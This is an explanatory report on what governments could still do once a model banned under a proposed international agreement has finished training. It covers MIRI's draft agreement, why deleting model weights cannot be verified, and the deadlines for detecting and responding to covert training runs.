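# What responses can still achieve after a prohibited AI model has finished training

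## What a finished model is and how an agreement would ban one

An AI model is a very large set of numbers that computers adjust, step by step, during training until they turn a question into a useful answer. Some researchers want an international agreement that forbids training above a certain size, because nobody yet knows how to keep much more capable systems under control. Such an agreement depends on catching violations during training, but a government or a company could hide its chips well enough that other countries learn of the model only once it is finished. By then the model is a set of files that its owner can copy and hide, and nobody can prove that every copy is gone.

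After a prohibited model has finished training, other countries can still demand its files, cut off the chips it runs on, keep it off the market, stop its owner from training it further, threaten the owner over its use, stop observing the agreement's limits themselves, or prepare for the harm. These responses act on different stages of a model's life.

### From chips to use

A large language model might have half a trillion weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Training starts in a data centre, on several thousand AI chips connected by fast links. The developer sets the weights to random values and begins pretraining. The model predicts the next word in a stretch of text, and a program works out which way to move each weight to make the prediction slightly better. The program moves every weight a little in that direction, then repeats the process with the next batch of text. After trillions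 of words, the model has learned grammar, facts, programming languages and a fair amount of reasoning, since all of these help with prediction.

Engineers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations it uses. The total is roughly the number of chips, times the operations each chip performs per second, times the length of the run in seconds. Engineers usually compare chips with Nvidia's H100, which is rated at 989 trillion operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, and count other chips in "H100-equivalents".

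The end of training is a blurry boundary because a model can be usable before then. Large training runs last weeks or months and hardware fails along the way, so developers periodically save copies of the weights, called checkpoints. Checkpoints are meant for recovering from crashes, but each is also a working model, somewhat weaker than the final one, that a thief or a hurried government could use.

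Reinforcement learning usually comes after pretraining. The model attempts maths problems, programming tasks or longer pieces of work, a grader scores the attempts, and training adjusts the weights to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Much of recent models' skill at long tasks comes from this stage. Developers also train the model to follow instructions and to refuse some requests.

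When training ends, the finished model is half a trillion numbers. At two bytes each, they take up one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. The chips used for training can then be used for other work.

Running a model is called inference. The operator loads the weights into the memory of some chips, enters a request and computes the answer, without changing the weights. One running copy needs a small fraction of the chips used for training, and the owner can run as many copies as it has chips for. A finished model's weights can still be changed, and any such change is called further training. Further training builds on pretraining, so it costs far less than starting over. A short run can remove the model's refusals, and a longer one can add skills.

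### The MIRI draft

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) is the most detailed draft of a ban so far, with articles, definitions and commentary. The drafters work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that AI could cause human extinction. Their agreement would stop everyone, possibly for decades, from building superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Because nobody can say at what size a model becomes dangerous, the draft sets cautious limits on computation. These limits are the drafters' best guesses, and they expect negotiators to revise them.

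| Limit in the draft | Size | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Strict Threshold | 10^24 FLOP | No training run may exceed it |
| Strict Post-training Threshold | 10^23 FLOP | No run that trains an existing model further may exceed it |
| Monitored Threshold | 10^22 FLOP | Larger runs need approval, monitoring and methods from an approved list |
| Covered chip cluster | More than 16 H100-equivalents in speed or memory (1,280 gigabytes) | The chips must sit in a monitored facility |

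The top limit is low by current standards. Scher and colleagues put the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 at about 4×10^24 FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B at about 5×10^24, so the ban would cover a repeat of either training run. Models from before the agreement stay legal to run, so two models with the same abilities can differ in legal status because one finished training before the agreement took effect and the other after. Whether a model is prohibited depends on how it was made and is a poor guide to how dangerous it is. The draft also treats unauthorised development beyond the limits as an attempt at superintelligence, so an accuser has to show how much computation was used, but not its purpose.

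The limit on further training is a tenth of the limit on new runs, and it covers any training on a model older than the agreement. The likely reason is that many of those models already took more than 10^24 operations to train, and a generous allowance would let developers take them well past anything the ban lets people build from scratch. Inspectors count either the 16-bit equivalent or the raw number of operations, whichever is higher, so a developer can't reduce the total by switching number formats.

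These limits mean little unless inspectors know where the chips are. Under the draft, governments would find existing chips through intelligence work, mandatory reporting, supply-chain records, power consumption and whistleblowers, then gather them into monitored clusters. New chips are easier to track because few companies make them. At first, inspectors would need ongoing physical access to the clusters to tell whether the chips are running existing models, which would remain allowed, or training new ones.

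Clusters of up to 16 H100-equivalents stay outside the system. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and very few individuals own that many. Running day and night at full rated speed, they would need about two years to reach 10^24 operations. On paper, splitting a big cluster into small ones doesn't exempt it, because chips in separate places count as one cluster if they work together over a network. The memory limit is meant to make such scattered training harder still. But that limit is 1,280 gigabytes, more than the weights of the one-terabyte model above take up, so a cluster too small to train a prohibited model in reasonable time may be large enough to hold one.

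The draft also restricts research, although it calls doing so "normally a bad idea". The reason it gives is that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by a factor of about three each year. The clusters that inspectors must watch would shrink at the same rate, until ordinary consumer computers became a concern. Some advances come in jumps. The draft cites an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about 7.2 on its own.

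Enforcement starts with diplomacy, sanctions and visa bans. If those fail, countries may escalate to other means to "disrupt, slow, or impede" the project. The draft includes a process for settling disputes so that countries don't act on a false alarm. The United States and China sit on an Executive Council that decides by consensus and approves challenge inspections, in which a suspect site is inspected at another party's request. Read literally, this lets either country hold up an inspection of its own sites. But the draft also supports both countries gathering their own intelligence, which would partly make up for this.

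These measures are all meant for the period before a dangerous model exists, as Scher and colleagues openly acknowledge. If a model can cause a catastrophe through inference alone, they write, governments must control inference as well as training, which would take more invasive measures than their framework contains. They use this point to argue for stopping early, but in making it they also admit that the draft can do much less once somebody has cheated successfully.

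Other proposals allow lawful models to keep improving. *AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026 as a recommendation rather than a forecast, describes a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040 while development continues under supervision. Most of the progress comes from added computing power, and the parties hold back improvements in algorithms. Lawful models can therefore catch up with a prohibited one, whereas under the MIRI draft the legal limit stays where it is unless the parties move it, so a model well above the limit could stay ahead of most lawful ones for as long as the ban holds. But inspectors probably have a harder job under Plan A, since they have to pick out an illegal training run among large legal ones.

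### Three times and four violators

Whether a response takes effect before the model exists depends on three lengths of time. Breakout time, a term from nuclear arms control, runs from the start of a violation until the prohibited model exists. Detection time runs from the start of the violation until another party knows about it. Response time runs from detection until a response takes effect, including the weeks or months governments spend arguing over the evidence and deciding what to do.

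Suppose a covert project needs eight months from its first hidden chip to a working model. A foreign intelligence service notices after six months, and governments take another four to agree on a chip embargo and make it effective. The embargo therefore arrives two months after the model is finished. Its residual value is the harm it can still prevent.

Under the MIRI draft, a violation can begin before any training does, because gathering more than 16 H100-equivalents outside a monitored facility is already prohibited. It is also hard to say exactly when a model is finished, since a late checkpoint may be good enough for the violator's purposes.

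Breakout time depends partly on how the agreement is designed. Scher and colleagues estimate that if governments dismantled existing AI chips and the factories that make them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild what a breakout requires. They decided against this so that people could keep using today's AI, and they accept a shorter breakout time in return. They are optimistic that strong verification and the will to enforce the agreement can compensate for that. If they are wrong, more will depend on the responses that remain after training.

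The effect of a response also depends heavily on who broke the ban. A member state has the most resources. It has its own chips, an intelligence service to guard the secret, territory that nobody else can search and, if it is the United States or China, a veto over the body that runs the agreement. It also has plenty to lose, because the other members can take away the lawful access to chips that membership gives it.

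A company is much easier to stop, provided that its government wants to stop it. Police can enter the building and courts can freeze the accounts. The draft also requires each member to prevent violations on its own territory, so if the government quietly sides with the company, the member state is itself cheating.

A state outside the agreement breaks no promise by training a prohibited model. The draft would deny it AI chips from the beginning, so threatening to withhold them afterward adds little. Members could still impose sanctions, use force, or offer it membership on good terms.

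A non-state group, such as a criminal gang or an extremist movement, might be able to pay for a training run of 10^24 operations, but it would find it harder to collect hundreds of chips unnoticed. It would more plausibly steal a finished model, or train published weights further on a cluster small enough to escape monitoring. Such a group may also have no economy that sanctions could damage and no known location that a state could threaten.

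### Where diplomacy stands

No treaty limits the training of AI models, and Scher and colleagues concede that there isn't the political will for the one they propose. The closest thing to a framework is a set of talks between the United States and China. They held their first AI dialogue in September 2026 as part of trade negotiations in New York, with Vice-Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent leading, according to Wallstreetcn's *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*. Days later, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Washington to continue the dialogue and to open a communication channel for AI incidents.

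It is unclear what would count as an incident, as Berkowitz (2026) pointed out at the time in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. A fund manager quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* asked whether a stolen model would qualify. The same question applies to the discovery of a secretly trained model. The channel could carry such an accusation, but there is no agreed limit on training yet that the accused could have violated.

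Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported Bessent's statement afterwards that the two had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. No written statement from the talks includes that understanding, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Trump also announced "joint guardrails" on AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details on what they would contain or when negotiations would start. Before the summit, Bessent had said he expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release. That would be useful, but such tests can take place after training has ended, and they would not cover a model its owner never intends to release.

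The next session of the dialogue was due in November. On the 24th, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described it as upcoming, and UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that both sides had confirmed the 27th. It is unclear whether the session took place that day or what it produced. Expectations were modest. Before the summit, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution said in The Straits Times that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

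## Why the destruction of a trained model cannot be verified

The simplest demand to make of a government caught with a prohibited model is that it destroy the model, but nobody knows how to show that no other copy exists. Suppose the government erases every machine in the data centre while foreign inspectors watch. Researchers know fairly well how to show that a particular device is empty, so with the right test the inspectors can confirm that those machines were erased. They still can't tell whether somebody copied the weights onto a drive the month before and took it home.

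### Proving that a device is empty

An inspector learns little by asking a computer what it has stored, because whoever controls the computer also controls its answers. Perito and Tsudik's *Secure Code Update for Embedded Devices via Proofs of Secure Erasure* (2010) introduced a way around this for small sensors, such as those in water and power networks, whose operators might want to remove malware remotely. The method, called a proof of secure erasure, makes the device store so much new data that no old data can remain.

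The verifier (the party that wants the proof) generates exactly enough random data to fill the device's memory. The device overwrites its entire memory with this data, and the verifier then asks for all of it back. Random data can't be compressed, so a device that returns every bit correctly must have used its whole memory to store the data.

Sending the full contents in both directions is slow, so Perito and Tsudik also let the device reply with a short checksum of the data. A device could compute an ordinary checksum as the data arrived, without storing any of it, so they chose a checksum that needs a key and used the last bits of the random data as the key. The device can't start calculating until all the data has arrived, so it must store the data first. On a sensor with 644 kilobytes of memory, sending the data took about 59 seconds and the fastest checksum took another 28.

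A verifier can save more time by checking a random sample. If a share *f* of the device holds something other than the verifier's data, the probability that *t* random checks hit that part at least once is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*t*. A server system built around Nvidia's GB200 chips might have 15 terabytes of disk storage. A one-terabyte model would take up a fifteenth of that, and a hundred random checks would detect it 99.9% of the time.

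The company Amodo Design has begun adapting the method to AI servers, as samdorey describes in *Memory Wipes*. Sending in enough random data to fill a whole rack would take two to three hours, so the engineers have each machine generate its own filler from a short seed. A cheat could then keep the seed, discard the filler and recompute any part the verifier requests. To prevent this, the engineers use a construction from *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* (Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues, 2024). Each value depends on earlier ones, and the verifier sets a time limit too short for recomputing them. The engineers calculate that a processor could perform about 41,000 steps in the millisecond they allowed, while recomputing a missing value would take at least 65,536.

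From tests on Nvidia's H200 chips, samdorey estimates that wiping the working memory of one GB200 tray would take 43 minutes. Wiping the disks too could take the total above 24 hours, because disks write slowly. Less than one gibibyte should be left unwiped, about a thousandth of the space a one-terabyte model needs. These are projections, and the engineers have so far run the whole procedure only on a Raspberry Pi, a hobbyist's computer, with a disk attached.

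Flash drives are harder to check than working memory because they move data around internally and can keep old data in places that ordinary software cannot access. Reading every physical block is the most reliable check, but *Security of IoT Device* (2022) calls this impractical because of the time and cost. *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* (Gil-Pons, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua, 2025) notes that this family of tests was not designed to prevent forensic recovery, since removing malware doesn't require it. Inspectors at a recall could avoid both problems by shredding the drives, which are cheap, and saving the AI chips.

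A machine can also fail the test even if nothing is hidden on it, because a faulty memory chip returns wrong values too. In the MIRI working paper *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya argues that the two sides need to agree beforehand on how to investigate such mismatches. Otherwise a side that is cheating can blame every failure on a bug, or a real bug can cause the agreement to collapse.

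The proof also assumes that the verifier knows how much memory the device has, that nobody has modified the hardware, and that the device gets no outside help during the test. Bursuc and colleagues write that a device can trivially defeat the older tests if it can hand the work to another machine. According to Gil-Pons and colleagues, every software-based protocol up to 2019 assumed that the device was isolated. The construction that Amodo uses relaxes this assumption, but any link to an outside machine still has to be slow. For the same reason, samdorey insists on wiping all parts of a cluster at once. If inspectors wiped the disks one at a time, the operator could move the data between disks to keep it from being erased.

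Inspectors can meet these conditions inside a building they control. To prove by the same method that a model no longer exists anywhere, they would have to wipe every storage device in the world at the same time. Someone could keep a copy on a drive in a safe without having to cheat, because that drive would never be tested.

### How easily a terabyte gets away

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, makes the fullest case that deletion cannot be verified. Barnett, who also works at MIRI, starts with the size of the files. The weights of the top open models, which anyone can download, total around one terabyte, or eight trillion bits. Dividing that by the speed of a connection gives the time needed to transfer them.

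| Link | Speed | Time for one terabyte at full speed |
|---|---|---|
| Home broadband | 100 megabits per second | About 22 hours |
| Office network | 1 gigabit per second | About 2 hours 15 minutes |
| Fast office network | 10 gigabits per second | About 13 minutes |
| Data-centre link | 400 gigabits per second | 20 seconds |

Real links run somewhat below these speeds, and saving the files to a drive can take longer than transferring them. The one-terabyte drive in samdorey's tests took about an hour and 35 minutes to fill. Governments act much more slowly. In the earlier example, the chip embargo came two months too late, and in that time an ordinary office connection could transfer the finished weights out of the building more than 600 times.

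The files are also easy to keep. One terabyte is a fifteenth of the disk space in the GB200 system above and about 0.2% of the storage in a full rack. Memory cards the size of a fingernail can hold that much, and compression can shrink the files further.

Barnett adds that training itself produces copies. Developers usually train with many instances of the weights on different chips, and they save checkpoints throughout. A two-month run that saves one a day leaves 60 usable checkpoints. Even an honest developer might struggle to list every place these files have been, including automatic backups.

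A developer required to delete a model's weights could keep a copy. Barnett notes that the developer would find it much easier than any outsider to get the weights out of its own secure hardware. He doubts that even tamper-proof logs of the whole training run would be enough to verify deletion. Copies may also have been moved elsewhere before monitoring began. He concludes that "the verifiable deletion of AI model weights is an unsolved problem", and that other states might be unable to confirm even a complete deletion.

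This does not prove that verified deletion is impossible. If inspectors controlled a data centre from the first day of training, they could monitor every route by which the weights might leave. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests something close to this for lawful models, with strong security to keep the weights inside a closely monitored data centre. Locking the weights to particular hardware might also help, if the developer did it in time. Barnett's argument is strongest for a covert project, which trains its model where no inspectors are present, so nobody can reconstruct afterwards what left the building.

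Most of the plans researchers have made for verifying AI agreements focus on chips, which makes them poorly suited to checking whether a trained model has been destroyed. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) explains this focus. Large clusters are detectable, governments can restrict access to them, and inspectors can measure how much computing they do. Data and algorithms, by contrast, are easy to copy and share. So is a stored model, which uses no electricity or chips until somebody runs it.

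### Iraq's missing weapons

Governments have faced a similar problem with physical weapons. In April 1991, after the Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to declare its chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles, and to surrender them for destruction under international supervision. That summer, Iraq secretly destroyed much of what it hadn't declared, with no inspectors present, leaving few usable records. It admitted destroying missiles and chemical weapons in 1992, but didn't admit to having made biological weapons until 1995.

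UN inspectors spent years trying to establish what had happened to Iraq's missiles and anthrax. They accounted for 817 of the 819 Scuds the Soviet Union had supplied by digging up fragments and comparing them with launch records. They made much less progress with the anthrax. Iraq said it had made about 8,500 litres and had destroyed whatever remained. But the inspectors had no production figure they trusted, and soil samples could show that Iraq had dumped anthrax at a site, but not how much.

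Inspectors still listed the anthrax as an unresolved issue in March 2003, when the United States and its allies invaded. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country afterwards, found no stockpiles. It concluded in 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991 and had probably got rid of its biological agents around the same time.

Iraq had destroyed the weapons but couldn't prove it. Few governments believed it, largely because it had lied for years, though the invasion had other causes too. The inspectors did best where they had an independent number to start from. They knew how many missiles the Soviet Union had supplied, so they could subtract those in storage and those destroyed to find how many were unaccounted for. Model weights are more like the anthrax, but they leave even less evidence of how much was made. Producing anthrax requires growth medium, and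 buying it leaves invoices. Copying a file uses up nothing and leaves the original unchanged, so inspectors have no total number of copies from which to subtract the ones destroyed.

The case also suggests why a government might refuse a recall. If it deletes its only copy and its rivals still suspect it, it has lost the model without gaining their trust. The rivals may also punish a state that did what they asked. Cankaya cites the overconfident assessment of Iraq's weapons as a warning against escalating on ambiguous technical evidence.

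### The Federal Trade Commission's orders

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has ordered companies to delete AI models. In 2021 it settled a case against Everalbum, a photo-storage company that had used customers' pictures to develop face recognition. The company had 90 days to delete the models and algorithms it had built from those pictures. As proof, the FTC required a written statement sworn under penalty of perjury. It reached a similar settlement in 2022 with WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, over data collected from children. In 2023 it required the pharmacy chain Rite Aid to delete images and the algorithms developed from them, and to direct third parties to do the same.

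Orders of this kind also let the FTC demand records and interview employees who agree to talk. They don't involve anything like a proof of secure erasure or a search for copies elsewhere, so the commission in effect accepts a signed statement that the model was deleted.

That is a sensible standard for the FTC, because a secret copy of a face-recognition model isn't worth much when the company can't sell it openly, and one forgotten backup harms few people. Anyone who signs a false statement also risks prosecution in a country where they can easily be brought to court. A recall of a company's model could work the same way. But if the government is the violator, no court has authority over the person who signs, and the hidden copy may be worth a great deal.

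### What a recall still achieves

A recall can do some good even if nobody can fully verify it. First, it reduces the number of copies. A model in use tends to spread across data centres, backup systems and contractors' computers, and a gang or a foreign intelligence service could steal it from any of them. A violator that hides one drive but otherwise obeys the order has still removed most of these opportunities for theft. For governments that fear theft more than they fear the violator itself, this could be the main reason to insist on a recall.

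The second benefit of a deletion order is that it ends lawful use. The owner can no longer openly offer the model to customers, install it in ministries or let university researchers work with it. A secret copy can serve only people who know about it. That may suit an intelligence agency, but it excludes most of the model's economic value.

A recall also creates a duty that somebody can be punished for breaching. Proving that a government trained a model illegally means reconstructing how much computing it used and when, whereas after a recall, finding that the owner still has a working copy is enough to prove a breach. Inspectors should therefore probably record a digital fingerprint of the weights before the machines are wiped, so that they can recognise any remaining copy. Any change to the weights, such as from further training, would stop an exact fingerprint from matching, and inspectors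 would then have to compare how the models behave.

The duty also gives an engineer who knows about a hidden drive a clear violation to report, and the engineer may have signed a false statement about it. Researchers disagree about how effective whistleblowing and interviews would be. Scher and Thiergart think that both are likely to be effective and have strong precedents. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) includes both among its six layers of verification but calls their effectiveness unclear, because whistleblowing depends on the number and loyalty of accomplices, and interviews depend on whether accomplices can lie undetected.

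A recall is hard to verify partly because insiders are much less likely to expose a stored copy than a training project. Baker and colleagues are concerned with projects that use thousands of chips for months, which need a large staff. Hiding a drive may take two or three people. Suppose each person who knows has a 5% chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others. If 100 people know, the chance that at least one reports it within the year is over 99%. If three know, it is 14%. The 5% is invented, and the real figure would be far lower in a police state, but the example shows how much the number of people matters. Exposure becomes more likely once the owner starts using the copy, because operators and analysts then have to know about it too.

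### When a rival could accept the result

No arms control agreement offers certainty, so it would be unreasonable to demand it here. Cankaya proposes a more practical standard, under which cheating should be either very likely to be detected or too small to matter. The proposal draws on a result from cryptography that cheaters who want to stay hidden are deterred when the chance of detection, multiplied by the loss from being caught, exceeds their expected gain.

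Suppose a hidden copy is worth $10 billion to a state, and getting caught would cost it $50 billion in sanctions and lost trade. Any chance of detection above 20% should deter it. If the copy is worth $40 billion, the chance has to exceed 80%, which a search for a single drive is unlikely to achieve. If the copy is worth more than the whole penalty, even certain detection won't deter the state. Any price put on a model is a guess, and the state will decide whether to cheat based on its own estimate.

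The rival also has to decide what to believe when inspectors find nothing. Suppose it initially puts the chance of a hidden copy at 50%. If the inspection would find an existing copy nine times out of ten, a clean result lowers that estimate to 9%. If it would find one only one time in ten, the estimate falls only to 47%. Wiping the declared machines is like the weaker inspection, however well the inspectors do it, because a careful cheat wouldn't leave the spare copy there. Interviews, defectors and intercepted messages are more useful to the rival than a perfect erasure test.

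How much doubt a rival can tolerate depends on what one surviving copy could do. For a model slightly above the legal limit, a sworn declaration, some interviews and a credible threat of sanctions might be enough. If a single copy could help build weapons or automate AI research, a 9% chance that it survives is still alarming, and any deletion procedure seems unlikely to reduce that chance much. Barnett accepts this. For models that could cause a catastrophe, or help build one that could, he recommends monitoring what the developer runs on its chips and whether any weights leave its systems. He warns that even this may fail if a copy got out earlier.

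## How the end of training becomes the deadline for a response

Since nobody can confirm that a finished model is gone, the surest response is one that takes effect before the model exists. That requires

detection time + response time < breakout time.

In the earlier example, detection took six months and the chip embargo took another four, but the breakout time was eight months. The embargo would have come in time if the intelligence service had noticed after three months, or if governments had agreed on it beforehand and could impose it within a month.

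Governments can shorten the response time without new technology. A government can detect a violation and understand it but still respond too late. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of a pause between two rival AI powers, cites a 1989 American assessment of START, the nuclear arms treaty. The assessment treated timely countermeasures as a separate task from collecting information and judging how much the cheating mattered.

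In Gan's model, two countries freeze their AI while one is six months behind, and that country secretly resumes work. The leader has to find out and restart its own programme before the rival catches up. If the cheating begins on the first day, the rival catches up in 12 months. Later cheating takes less time because both sides keep adding chips during the pause. With computing power doubling every six months, a rival that starts cheating a year into the pause catches up in 8.6 months, and one that starts after two years catches up in 5.7. Discovering the cheating ten months after it starts could therefore be soon enough if it began on the first day, but would be too late if it began a year into the pause.

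Detection is also partly luck, so Gan treats it as something that might happen in any month. If monitoring takes 31 months on average to expose a secret project, the chance of exposing it within the first window of 12 months is 32%. When the window shrinks to 5.7 months, the chance falls to about 17%, so inspectors who are no less effective become about half as likely to succeed in time. Gan took the inputs from a scenario and the months are illustrative, but the window would shrink under any agreement that lets chips accumulate. To prevent this, Scher and colleagues would let their Executive Council cap yearly chip production.

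### From a large site to a small file

Until training ends, a government can stop the model by shutting down the chips it is being trained on. The largest known AI data centre has roughly 700,000 H100-equivalents, 1.1 gigawatts of power capacity and $35 billion in capital costs, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends. At the same ratios, a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents would need about 16 megawatts and $500 million in capital. A government could interfere with its suppliers, builders or grid connection. Scher and colleagues expect that sites with 100,000 chips would be easy to find, and probably sites with 10,000 too. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and think those with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find.

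Cutting the power halfway through a training run leaves the owner with a half-trained model. Cutting it the day after the run ends still stops the owner from using the chips, but the weights may already be stored somewhere else. Barnett writes that a frontier model may require 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a single cluster of a few chips to run. Soon after training ends, the search therefore shifts from a building that satellites can see to a cluster small enough to fit in an office.

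The MIRI draft follows the same logic. It requires a country that discovers an illegal training run to report it and to halt it "if it is ongoing". If the run has ended, that clause requires only the report.

### How fast hidden chips could train a model

How long governments have to respond depends on how many chips escape monitoring. Aaron Scher, a co-author of the MIRI draft, guesses that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents would escape, but stresses that nobody knows. Some owners might hide chips before the agreement starts, and others might pool gaming chips and modify them. He expects the number to fall over time as hidden chips wear out and inspectors find others.

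The training times below are calculated from his guess. Each is the total number of operations divided by the number of chips and by 4×10^14 useful operations per chip per second, which is about 40% of an H100's rated speed. The last column is for a training run about the size of Grok 4's, the largest known in Epoch AI's data.

| Hidden H100-equivalents | 10^24 FLOP (MIRI draft's limit) | 10^26 FLOP | 5×10^26 FLOP |
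|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | About 3 days | About 290 days | About 4 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 29 days | About 145 days |
| 500,000 | 1.4 hours | 6 days | 29 days |

The calculation favours the violator by assuming that one project controls all the chips, connects them with fast links and runs them without interruption. The hidden chips would probably belong to several countries and companies, and 500,000 in one place would rival the largest known data centre. An owner who spread them over many small sites would lose some efficiency and have to trust many technicians. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) suggests that one of those technicians might report the network, or that an inspection of one site might lead to the others. But Scher and colleagues' own estimates assume 8-bit arithmetic at half the rated speed, which would shorten every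 time in the table by a factor of about 2.5.

The table also leaves out the work that comes before a final run. Most of OpenAI's computing in 2024 went to experiments, according to media reports summarised by Epoch AI. A project that follows published methods should in theory need fewer experiments, but when Epoch AI examined spending by two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, only MiniMax's figures fitted this.

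Even with these allowances, training a model just over the legal limit takes too little time for governments to respond during the run. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) describes a statistical test of power use that caught most disguised training runs within a day, but a project with 100,000 chips would have passed the limit of 10^24 operations in seven hours. About one in seven runs using the best disguise still escaped the test after a day, though that disguise needed 93% more computing, which would nearly double the times in the table. Power monitoring also works only at known sites, and inspectors might never find a site of 1,000 chips, which would reach the limit in a month.

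For such a model, the usable deadline comes when the chips are being assembled, before training starts. Gathering thousands of chips involves orders, shipments, construction and a power supply, and is already a violation under the MIRI draft. If the covert project in the eight-month example had 10,000 chips, it might spend all but the last three days preparing. The intelligence service that noticed in month six would have found a half-filled building and no training run. Governments would have to decide whether to act on that, knowing that some such buildings will turn out to be for harmless work.

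The agreement would be especially vulnerable in its first months. Scher and colleagues give countries 120 days to locate their chip clusters, move them into declared facilities and register them. In that time, 100,000 chips could perform about 4×10^26 operations, nearly as many as the largest known training run. Longer negotiations would make the problem worse. New global AI computing capacity is doubling every nine months, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, so if a constant share of chips escaped monitoring, the hidden stock would grow too.

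Missing the deadline for a model just over the limit may not be a disaster, because the drafters set the limit low as a precaution. A much larger model would be more worrying, but its owner would have to keep the project secret for longer. Running 10^26 operations on 10,000 chips takes most of a year, which leaves time for a leak, an inspection and perhaps an embargo.

### When a model counts as finished

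A training run of 10^26 operations on 10,000 chips passes the legal limit on its third day, and every checkpoint after that is a prohibited model. If a government stops the run halfway, the owner keeps a model trained with 5×10^25 operations, fifty times the limit. That is still better than letting the run finish, because each week of delay adds another 2.4×10^24 operations, more than twice what the agreement allows for an entire model.

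Reinforcement learning makes it even harder to say when training ends. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) estimates that the best share of a computing budget to use for reinforcement learning rather than pretraining rises from about 20% for a model with 50 million weights to about 28% for one with 680 million. These models are tiny, and the largest developers may divide their budgets quite differently.

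If the 28% applied to the 290-day run, pretraining would end around day 208. A government that seized the site that day would leave the owner with a model that had broad knowledge but was probably still poor at long tasks. Completing the reinforcement learning would take another 2.8×10^25 operations, or more than two years on 1,000 chips. Intervening between the two stages could therefore still achieve quite a lot, even though a working model already exists.

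Training also has no fixed end point. Developers alternate between further training and tests until the model meets their specification, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains. An owner who fears a raid can decide that the latest version is good enough.

Frontier training runs have been getting longer by a factor of about 1.4 a year, and Epoch AI estimates that the longest sensible run is about 8.6 months. Its central estimate is that developers will reach that length around May 2027, with a range from August 2025 to September 2029. Beyond that length, a shorter run that started later, with better chips and algorithms, would produce a better model by the same date.

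A simple version of the calculation reproduces the figure. If the progress a developer gets from each dollar of computing grows at a continuous yearly rate *g*, the best length for a run is 1/*g* years. Epoch AI assumes that algorithms improve threefold a year and that the computing a dollar buys grows 1.35-fold a year. So *g* is ln 3 + ln 1.35, or about 1.4, and the best length is about 0.715 years, or 8.6 months.

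A covert project under a ban would gain less by waiting than a commercial developer would, because it couldn't easily buy better chips and, if the restrictions on research worked, couldn't count on better algorithms either. It might therefore start with the chips it had and train for longer. That would give other countries more time to notice, although the owner would have useful checkpoints for much of that time.

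The owner also has work to do after training. As Barnett points out, nobody, not even the owner, can currently know what a new system will be able to do before training it. The owner has to test the model, connect it to the tools and data it needs, and find people who can use it and keep it secret. This could take weeks or months, during which the model would do little or no harm.

### Creation or large-scale use

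Barnett rates both developing and publishing a catastrophically dangerous model as "almost impossible" to reverse. His definition covers models that can cause a catastrophe directly, models that can substantially help to build such a model, and models that someone could modify to do either. He argues that once such a model exists, governments would have to control every cluster able to run it, including small ones, which may be prohibitively difficult. On this view, the end of training is very nearly the final deadline for a response, and even stopping at an earlier checkpoint may be too late.

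Even if Barnett's argument about copies is right, large-scale use may still be a second, later deadline, because many uses require a lot of inference. Replacing thousands of programmers or intelligence analysts, for example, would take many copies working at once, and therefore many chips. Barnett himself allows that if dangerous results require a great deal of inference, they may be feasible only on large clusters that inspectors already monitor.

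The usefulness of the second deadline depends on the harm. If the model could produce a workable weapon design in an afternoon, a few chips would be enough, and a response that waited for large-scale use would come too late. If other countries mainly fear the economic or military advantage of running a million copies, they may still have months to respond after training ends. AI research is a harder case. Running many copies would speed it up, but Barnett worries that a model able to automate it could drive rapid progress in algorithms through inference alone. Better algorithms would reduce the number of chips needed for the next model, so even modest early use could make later responses harder.

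In Gan's model, the leader counts as having lost its strategic position once the violating rival overtakes its frozen AI. This happens in one of Gan's examples, because the leader waits out the full 36-month pause before restarting. But the leader's research is so much faster that it is still the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, in month 39.6. The rival's temporary lead therefore matters only if the rival can do something decisive while it lasts, such as carry out an attack.

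### How the residual value falls

Each further event in a model's life takes away something that a response could have prevented.

| Event | What it is now too late to prevent | What a response may still prevent |
|---|---|---|
| First checkpoint above the limit | The existence of a prohibited model | A much stronger model from the same run |
| End of training | Completion of the model | Copying, use and further training |
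| First copy elsewhere | Survival of the model if the site is lost | Use that needs many chips, and further spread |
| Use at scale | The first large gains or harms | Continued use and work on a successor |
| Successor | The step up to a better model | Release of either model, and the next successor |
| Public release | Access for anyone with suitable chips | Part of the harm, if defences are ready |

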